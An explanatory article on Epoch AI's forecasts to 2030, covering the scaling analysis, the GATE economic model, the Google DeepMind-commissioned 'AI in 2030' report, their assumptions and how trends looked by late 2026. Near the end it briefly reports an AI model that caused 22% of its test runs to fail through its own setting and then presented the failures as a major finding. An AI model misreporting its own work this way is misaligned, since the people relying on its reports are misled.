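# Epoch AI's forecasts to 2030: the scaling analysis, the GATE model and the AI in 2030 report

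## The three forecasts and who made them

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and forecasts where the technology is going. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers cataloguing machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation in 2022 after the group's paper on trends in training computation did well. *Announcing Epoch* named seven founding members, including Jaime Sevilla, who still runs the institute. They aimed to improve forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The staff now keep public databases of AI models, chips, data centres and investment. They also test new models, write their own tests and study the economics of automation. The institute makes no policy recommendations.

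Most of Epoch AI's money comes from grants. Its *Funders* list, which covers gifts of $70,000 or more, shows about $48 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. Nearly half of that came from a single grant in October 2026. Epoch AI also sells research and advice to clients including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU AI Office. It keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

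Three Epoch AI publications look to 2030 or beyond. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (the 2024 scaling analysis), published in August 2024, examines whether developers could physically keep enlarging their biggest training runs about fourfold a year. It concludes that runs of 2e29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. *GATE*, published in March 2025 by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates investment and growth in a world economy where computation gradually takes over human work. The model projects growth at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3% a year while automation proceeds. *AI in 2030* (the 2030 report), published in September 2025, examines what happens if current trends persist. It projects that the largest models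 of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computation of 2025's largest, and that AI will at the least be a valuable tool for scientific research.

The word "forecast" fits some of these works better than others. The 2024 scaling analysis estimated what is technically possible and left aside whether anyone would pay for it. In the launch post for GATE (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, the team advised against treating its outputs as precise quantitative predictions. Only *AI in 2030* offers a baseline for what will probably happen. GATE draws on years of the institute's own estimates, and *AI in 2030* cites the scaling analysis, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

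### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. Training a large model takes so many that researchers write the totals in powers of ten, where 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2e25 FLOP, so 2e29 is four orders of magnitude more.

The totals come from fairly simple arithmetic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 1e15 operations a second at the numerical precision Meta used, so running them all at full speed for that time would produce about 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the actual total at 4e25 FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged around 40% of their rated speed.

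Training compute is the total computation a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards. Before late 2024, using more inference compute was usually an inefficient way to get better answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, then made it much more efficient. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to be roughly comparable to its training compute.

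Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, which a plain count of FLOP doesn't capture. Erdil and colleagues therefore use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. In their example, if a class of programs that solve logic problems has become 300 times better since the 1990s, one operation today is worth 300 of the old ones. For AI, they cite three estimates of how long algorithmic progress takes to double the value of a given amount of computation (8, 9 and 16 months) and settle on about a year. At that pace, a developer who quadruples physical compute in a year ends up with eight times the effective compute.

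The number is convenient, but the GATE paper acknowledges what it leaves out. An innovation may reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a huge one. Some training steps must happen in sequence, so adding chips does not speed them up. A good deal of algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, for instance by training a small model to imitate a large one, but does less to extend what the best models can do. A forecaster who counts those savings in full as progress at the frontier will overestimate that progress.

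A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. GPQA, for example, consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI uses benchmarks to draw conclusions about what AI can do from quantities of computation.

### Why Epoch AI forecasts from compute

The institute's researchers treat computation as the input that sets the pace of AI progress. Erdil and colleagues support this partly with a historical example. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the rate chips were improving, the gap would close in about 40 years, and by 2016 computers had become impressive at vision. One good prediction is weak evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to the 2030 report that attempts to estimate the computation needed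 for human-level AI from the brain or from evolution have given highly variable results.

Scaling laws are stronger evidence than historical trends because experimenters can vary scale while keeping the rest of a model's design and training fixed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a simple formula predicts a language model's performance from a few broad properties, such as its size and the number of training examples. But performance here means how well the model predicts the next piece of text, which is less closely related to how well it does useful work. According to Epoch AI, training compute is associated with less than half of the variation in GPQA scores (R² = 0.45) across many models with different designs and training data.

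Extrapolating past trends has also worked before, at least for the inputs. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and someone who had extended that trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

People often object that new algorithms matter more than scale, and that data will run short first. On algorithms, Epoch AI follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of more computation win in the long run. It cites the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one example. It adds that researchers may need large amounts of compute to discover better algorithms, though it claims only "some" evidence for this. On data, it says that public text and other media will suffice for at least a few more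 years, and that developers can increasingly use computation to generate training material.

Reasoning models only partly fit this argument. Many researchers had expected that developers would need a better way to use inference compute, and the technique worked only once models were large enough, which fits the compute-first view. But the change in technique produced sudden gains, and Epoch AI concedes that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict. If compute is not the bottleneck, capabilities could improve faster than the 2030 report projects. The report's forecasting method works best for abilities that have already begun to improve with scale. It gives no date for abilities that have yet to appear, or for AI that can do any cognitive task a skilled person can.

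### The authors

Edu Roldán's Epoch AI staff page lists seven authors for the 2024 scaling analysis, with Jaime Sevilla first. Four of them also worked on GATE: Sevilla, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Roldán. The other three are Ben Cottier, Josh You and Pablo Villalobos.

Appendix A of the GATE paper lists each person's contribution. Erdil initiated the project, built the early prototype and played a central part in the theory. Andrei Potlogea refined the economic model and contributed much of the technical exposition. Besiroglu coordinated the modelling, engineering and writing. Anson Ho calibrated parameter values and handled outside comments, Sevilla helped with the engineering and writing, and Matthew Barnett contributed to the writing and the parameter settings. Roldán led the software engineering, Matej Vrzla built the interactive version in which readers can change the assumptions,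 and Robert Sandler worked on its design. Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt, from outside the project, reviewed the work at length.

Less than a month after GATE's release, three of its six core contributors, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), announced a company in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*. They planned to produce the data and tests that AI developers would need to fully automate work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported for Fortune that Barnett had already left Epoch AI by then and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), puts the group at Besiroglu "and three other employees", one more person than signed the announcement.

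GATE thus lost the person who started it and the person who coordinated it. The paper had promised regular updates, and the launch post a detailed technical follow-up within months. Neither appears among the ten pieces at the top of Epoch AI's forecasting page, *The future of AI*, dated November 2025 to July 2026. The model's documentation is still online, and some people who know the model remain at Epoch AI: Sevilla, Ho, Roldán and Sandler are on its 2026 staff list, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. The departures may explain the missing follow-up, but so may a change in priorities, since Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that the institute changes its focus fairly often. One small sign of how much the work depended on Erdil is a drafting note left in the paper's appendix on solving the model. It mentions a conversation with "Ege" about why GATE needs a different solution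 method from the one economists normally use, and suggests adding some of that discussion.

The authorship of the 2030 report is harder to establish. Its title page and closing pages name only the institute. An online bibliography lists it as Owen (2025), *What will AI look like in 2030?*, with David Owen, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, as sole author. But the bibliography is a second-hand source, and the report's disclaimer uses the plural "authors". Owen is still probably a lead author, because the report relies on an earlier paper of Owen's for one of its main premises, that benchmark scores rise predictably with scale once they have begun to move.

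### Google DeepMind's commission

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the 2030 report. Epoch AI discloses this on the title page and at the top of the web summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?* In both places, it states that all views and conclusions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect Google DeepMind's position.

Epoch AI's public list of funders has a 2024/25 entry for Google DeepMind that reads "Joint report", almost certainly this one, but it doesn't include the price. As a general policy, Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. "Joint" suggests that the sponsor played a larger part than the disclaimer implies, although Epoch AI uses the same word for its work with Stanford's AI Index and with the Electric Power Research Institute. Epoch AI also says that it prefers partners who give good feedback. Comments from Google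 DeepMind's staff would be consistent with that preference and with the authors having the final say on the content.

When deciding whether to accept a partner, Epoch AI now considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Sevilla published a similar list of tests in June 2025, three months before the 2030 report, but it did not include this one. Sevilla wrote there that the institute shares what the data shows and does not tailor it to a narrative. These are statements of policy, and the terms of this contract may have been stricter or looser.

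A sponsor can also shape a report through the choice of subject. "AI in 2030" concentrates on scientific research because leading AI developers have made it an explicit goal, and it cites Google DeepMind as one of them. It acknowledges credible arguments that automating ordinary work across the economy offers developers larger incentives and easier problems. Its bibliography includes several Google blog posts on topics such as fuel-saving routes and methane mapping, which fit an appendix on how AI could reduce emissions. None of this affects the projections for computation, and parts of the report are hardly promotional. For example, it predicts that few if any of the drugs on sale by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

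The published complaints about Epoch AI's independence have mostly concerned other matters. Dyos reported that after the Mechanize announcement, X users questioned the institute's integrity, and one said the news nearly confirmed that its research had been feeding directly into the development of more capable AI. Epoch AI did not immediately comment. Sevilla answered in *What is Epoch?* that incubating companies is not the institute's purpose and that its staff hold varied beliefs about AI. He granted that many of its projects may advance the technology, but said the institute chooses them for what they add to public understanding. His reply explains the institute's motives but largely leaves unanswered the critics' concern about the effects of its work.

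The dispute over FrontierMath bears more directly on the forecasts, because the 2030 report extrapolates scores on this set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions. According to Epoch AI's staff page *Jaime Sevilla*, which summarises the institute's January 2025 clarification, OpenAI owns those questions and has access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-question holdout set.

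A developer with inside knowledge of a test can raise its scores faster than its models' real ability improves, and a trend line through those scores would project that error into the future. Sevilla admitted in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the results of the company's models, and called it a mistake that the institute had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of later benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name the funders on release. The notice on the title page of the 2030 report, published three months later, meets the same disclosure standard.

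## Can training runs keep growing to 2030?

The 2024 scaling analysis starts from the largest training runs of mid-2024, which used about 5e25 FLOP, and from the record's growth of about fourfold a year. If that growth continued for six more years, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much. Epoch AI then asked whether a single developer could get enough electricity, chips and data for a run of that size, and whether the chips could exchange results fast enough to finish it. For each of these limits, Epoch AI estimated the largest run possible by 2030, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months. The ranges it gives are 80% confidence intervals.

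### The four limits

Epoch AI estimated power needs by scaling up from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. Each of the 16,000 H100 chips, with its share of cooling and supporting equipment, needs about 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A 2e29 FLOP run is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would do four times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average at the time.

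Epoch AI expected a single campus to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A developer would have to split a larger run between regions. US data centre capacity was about 40 GW and might reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The researchers guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into one run. Allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, they estimated 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The distance between sites should not prevent such a run, because synchronising them would take only about a tenth of a second even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking the main US data centre regions. That would allow about 240 million updates to the model in 300 days.

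The forecast depends heavily on runs lasting three times as long as Llama's 72 days. At 72 days, a 2e29 run would need about 17 GW, twice the central estimate of what one company could obtain. Runs may well stay short. In its 2030 report, Epoch AI cites reports that frontier training has settled at around two months, since a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. But the power supply estimate is cautious, because it relies on growth that utilities and analysts already forecast and leaves out what a developer could gain by paying for new power plants. Gas and solar plants can take under two years to build, though new transmission lines take about ten.

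The chip estimate is in H100-equivalents, which measure speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI found that the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had plenty of silicon wafers, because two million H100s would take only about 5% of its yearly capacity for wafers of that class. The main limits were packaging, in which TSMC joins processors to fast memory, and the supply of that memory. Based on suppliers' expansion plans, Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, then subtracted the chips that rival labs would own or that would be busy serving users. Its median estimate gave one developer 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

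Developers measure text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter. Put together, these give a simple formula for a run on D tokens:

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for roughly 8e28 FLOP, which is less than half of what the trend requires. Images and video could add about 400 trillion more if each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, a rate that Epoch AI calls an extremely rough guess. After allowing for poor-quality material and repeated use of good material, Epoch AI estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the data, this 50-fold range becomes 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, by far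 the widest range of the four constraints.

The last limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes from steps that must happen in order. A model processes one batch of data and updates its parameters before starting the next. Within each batch, the data pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at every layer. These exchanges and the calculations between them take at least 110 microseconds per layer when the chips share a server, and about 400 in a cluster of 300 million H100s. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so the total delay grows. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these bring little benefit. Epoch AI estimated that this limits training runs to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

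| Limit | Middle value (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e29 | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 9e29 | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 3e30 | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 2e31 | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median. For the other limits, it is the geometric mean of the two ends of each range.

Power is the first limit on the growth of training runs, followed by chips. The order could change if developers spent heavily, because power supply is probably easier to expand than chip production. The US added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, whereas new chip factories need very specialised equipment and labour. Data could also become a limit before chips if training on images and video turns out to improve models little.

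A 2e29 run is "feasible" in the sense that one company could do it if it spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster. Epoch AI thought it plausible that someone would, citing reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre, but did not include the investment decision in its analysis. The ranges also depend partly on judgement, because the researchers chose the model's inputs from the evidence they could find and from their "own guesses and intuitions".

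### From feasible to expected

The 2030 report projects what will happen if investment keeps growing. Epoch AI expects the largest run of 2030 to use about 1e29 FLOP, half the figure in its 2024 scaling analysis, and describes this as 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models. These numbers don't quite match, because Epoch AI puts the largest known run of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, and 1,000 times that would be 5e29.

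The cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. A developer can use the same cluster for many models, so each model's share of the cost would be in the billions. Epoch AI argues that AI companies could justify the expense if their revenue kept tripling every year, which would take it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. A chart caption in the same report gives past growth as two- to threefold a year, and tripling for five years would produce nearly eight times as much annual revenue as doubling. But investors may pay before the revenue arrives, as they did with the early web.

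Power for the largest runs has grown 2.1-fold a year and would reach about 10 GW by 2030. A month before the 2030 report, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a separate estimate of 4 to 16 GW in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). *Scaling Intelligence* divides the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute by the expected annual gains in hardware efficiency (33% to 52%) and run length (10% to 20%). This gives power growth of roughly 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, starting from runs that drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025. The report estimates only demand and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

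The main projection in Epoch AI's 2030 report is that AI as a whole will use 1.2% of world electricity in 2030, with demand growing about 1.6-fold a year. The report also says in its introduction that the share could easily be 2% or more, and it calculates 2.4% by doubling consumption every year from 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 to 640 TWh in 2030. That calculation is one doubling short, because doubling every year over those seven years would give 1,280 TWh, or nearly 5%.

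The report also projects that installed chip capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year while training runs grow four- to fivefold. Runs can outpace capacity for a while because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity in 2025. But if runs grow fourfold a year and last no longer than they do now, that share reaches about 40% by 2030, and at fivefold growth it passes 100%. A run of 1e29 FLOP would fit comfortably within the projected capacity, but growth at the rate Epoch AI says will continue might exceed it.

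User demand could further reduce the compute available for training, but Epoch AI expects developers to keep dividing compute fairly evenly between training models and running them (inference), because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer. For example, a lab might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of ten, the lab can get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 to 20.

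### What replaces human text

Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI thinks developers could use up the public stock of human text before 2027. It expects synthetic data, which AI models generate, to fill much of the gap. In fields such as programming, checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, run automatic tests on the attempts and train on the successes. The Chinese company DeepSeek is estimated to have generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems when it trained its R1 reasoning model.

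The 2024 scaling analysis left synthetic data out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI calculated that generating the data might take as much compute as training on it, doubling the total compute needed. It also noted the risk of "model collapse", in which models trained too heavily on other models' output stagnate or get worse.

Vladimir Nesov makes a more pessimistic case in the 2025 forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. Nesov estimates that a 5e28 FLOP run in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 400 trillion. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, but Nesov doubts that repetition could provide enough tokens.

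Nesov also questions whether training on self-generated solutions adds new abilities. The essay cites an experiment in which models trained this way did better than the original models when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the originals overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Epoch AI acknowledges similar evidence in a footnote. But the training in the experiment was short, at most 450 steps, and Nesov accepts that much more compute might produce a different result.

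### Construction times and funding

Even with enough power, chips and data, large training runs take time to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in an essay that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a project and deploying the finished model. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months. Building a large data centre takes one to two years. A $300 billion investment might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors who are unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in stages so they can see the returns from each one, and each stage takes longer than the last.

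Epoch AI applied this argument to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The argument applies mainly to a lab's total stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the essay later puts it at eight months per tenfold increase, possibly only four. xAI also built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

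Nesov argues that limits on funding would cause a sharper slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year from GPT-4 in 2022 to the systems due in 2026, mostly because developers spend more. If that trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, computing power would grow only as fast as the amount each dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

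One commenter replied that chip production would keep expanding and put the later growth rate at 1.56-fold. Others pointed out that chipmakers' profit margins would fall if demand stopped rising. Nesov answered that removing those margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. Both sides assume that funding stops growing, and they disagree about how severe the slowdown would be. The argument no longer applies if AI earns enough to justify a $770 billion system.

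A limit on the length of training runs could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI found that longer runs had provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then need more power at any one time.

### The record by late 2026

The largest known training run has fallen below trend. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest, at about 5e26 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from mid-2024 would have given 2e26 in mid-2025 and 8e26 in mid-2026, so Grok 4 was well above trend when it was released. Developers may have since completed larger runs that outsiders can't measure.

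Growth in model size also paused for a time. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, says larger models returned in late 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as likely examples.

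Developers have the hardware for an on-trend run. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the nine-month doubling it had measured for leading AI supercomputers up to 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. The site's projected capacity was 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of its rated speed, it could complete a training run of about 4e27 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the 1.6e27 FLOP that the trend requires for the end of 2026.

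The sites that Epoch AI knew of in June 2026 suggest slower growth after that. The largest, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, while the seven-month doubling would give about 6.5 million. This is consistent with lead times getting longer, although developers may have plans that Epoch AI had not found.

Chip sales are growing in line with the assumptions of the 2024 scaling analysis. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The scaling analysis assumed 30% to 100% more chips each year and 44% more speed per chip, which together imply growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year. The headline refers to capacity,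 but the figure describes growth in quarterly sales since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

The installed stock is all the chips sold that are still in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that it had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million in January 2030, close to the 600 million in the 2030 report. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. If that figure describes the stock, it is slightly above the projected 2.3-fold.

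Electricity use is well above the projections. A July 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Even 20 GW, drawn continuously, comes to 175 TWh a year. Use in 2026 would have been about 40 TWh on the path to 1.2% of world electricity, and 80 TWh if it had doubled every year from 2023. The 2030 report's starting figure of 10 TWh was probably too low, and its 1.2% projection now looks too low as well.

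Spending by the leading labs is growing faster than the lead-time essay anticipated. OpenAI's spending on compute is rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue also seems to be broadly on trend, though the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that rapid growth in revenue and funding had let both companies add compute faster than the world as a whole. The growth in spending is consistent with revenue tripling each year, but investors could also be covering a widening gap between spending and revenue.

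According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world total for a few more years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can produce chips, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If it has, those companies must pay for further growth out of savings, borrowing or new investment, which bears on Nesov's question about how long funding can keep rising.

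## What benchmark trends say AI will be able to do

In its report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extended trends in benchmark scores to project what future models will be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

### How the extrapolation works

The researchers chose benchmarks relevant to each field and collected scores from public leaderboards and from developers' announcements of new models. They kept only the models that were plausibly the best at the time. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw result of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

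They fitted a sigmoid to these points, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up and flattens near the top. The simplest version is:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here, s is the rescaled score, t is the date, m is the date when scores pass halfway, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is symmetrical, so the best models should take as long to go from 50% to 90% as they took to go from 10% to 50%. Forecasts are therefore more reliable once scores have reached the middle of the range.

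Epoch AI drew a 90% prediction interval around each curve, which reflects how far past scores scatter around the curve and how uncertain the fitted values are. It warned that its overall uncertainty was larger. For example, the interval assumes that the curve is S-shaped.

Although Epoch AI argues that compute drives progress, it fitted the scores against calendar time. The projected dates therefore assume that compute, algorithms and data keep improving at roughly their past combined pace.

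The method works only once scores have begun to rise, because nobody can tell how much more compute models need while they are still guessing at random. In September 2025, it therefore couldn't forecast progress on proving substantial new theorems without human help, which Epoch AI listed among the tasks that had improved little with scale. It also couldn't forecast progress on large open-ended software projects, which no benchmark covered well. Epoch AI therefore presented its projections as a minimum. Models could solve every existing benchmark and still fail at tasks that no benchmark measures.

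### Projections for the four fields

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with automatic tests that show whether a fix works. The best models scored about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI projected that AI would solve the benchmark in 2026. Almost all of its problems require changes to only one or two files. RE-Bench is harder. Its research engineering tasks resemble take-home tests for job applicants and take a person about eight hours. Epoch AI projected that AI would solve it in 2027. By 2030, it expected AI to fix faults, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own.

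FrontierMath's problems have answers that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 2030 report said that models could solve the benchmark as early as 2027. Mathematicians expected such a model to check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work, while people chose the direction and supplied the insight. Epoch AI was less confident about mathematics than about software, because the benchmark is further from mathematicians' daily work and models might find some numerical answers by brute force. It thought it plausible that AI would prove substantial results autonomously before 2030.

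In molecular biology, PoseBusters tests how well a model predicts the way a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. Epoch AI expected models to solve it within a few years. ProtocolQA tests models on questions about laboratory procedures, and Epoch AI projected that models would solve it by 2030, with large uncertainty. Epoch AI gave a longer and vaguer timeline for predicting whether any two proteins will interact, because existing methods produced many false positives.

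Patients would benefit much later. A new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so drugs approved in 2030 were probably already in trials in 2025. About half of the remaining candidates fail at each of the three trial phases, so roughly one in eight passes them all. AI could save more time before trials begin. One study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first clinical trial.

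For weather, Epoch AI drew a timeline of milestones instead of fitting a curve. AI systems already beat traditional forecasts of temperature, pressure, wind and rain by 10% to 30%, and they need little computing power to run. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while the leading traditional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch AI expected the main gains to come from more data and from better probabilities for rare events such as hurricanes. Such events are hard to learn to predict because records of extreme weather are scarce.

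### The productivity estimate

Epoch AI also expects AI assistants to make desk-based research at least 10% to 20% more productive. It based this estimate on studies of software engineers rather than on the benchmark curves, and assumed that mathematicians and theoretical biologists would eventually benefit to a similar degree, even if their work is harder to automate. The gain applies to individual tasks, so productivity across a whole job would rise less. A biologist who spends half the week at a desk and becomes 20% more productive there would get about 9% more done overall.

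The report's main source is a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues, who combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Of the 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks than those without. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

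Becker and colleagues, at the research organisation METR, found the opposite in 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Becker and colleagues counted seven such studies, including their own, which found a negative result. The other six found gains of 20% to 70%. Epoch AI took 20% as its starting point but acknowledged that Becker and colleagues' study arguably had the most thorough method. That trial measured time, whereas the trial by Cui and colleagues counted finished tasks, a number that can rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

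In February 2026, METR reported results from a second round. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time for developers who returned from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks to avoid having to work without AI. The newer results fit Epoch AI's range, but developers have since replaced the tools studied with much more capable agents. A minimum of 10% to 20% now looks low for programming and remains largely untested for other desk research.

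### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI said its projections might be too optimistic because benchmarks may not represent real work, and because developers may overfit their models to the tests, which would raise scores more than ability.

The institute has since used its own work to investigate the first problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models five kinds of task, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would reject or revise work of that quality from a person. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

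A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models had also failed to meet the standard. The tests cover a few tasks at one employer, and the standard is strict because models must meet every criterion. The models have already passed one task, making basic charts, which Epoch AI now partly automates.

AI agents have improved faster on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so even the best agent still fails on most projects.

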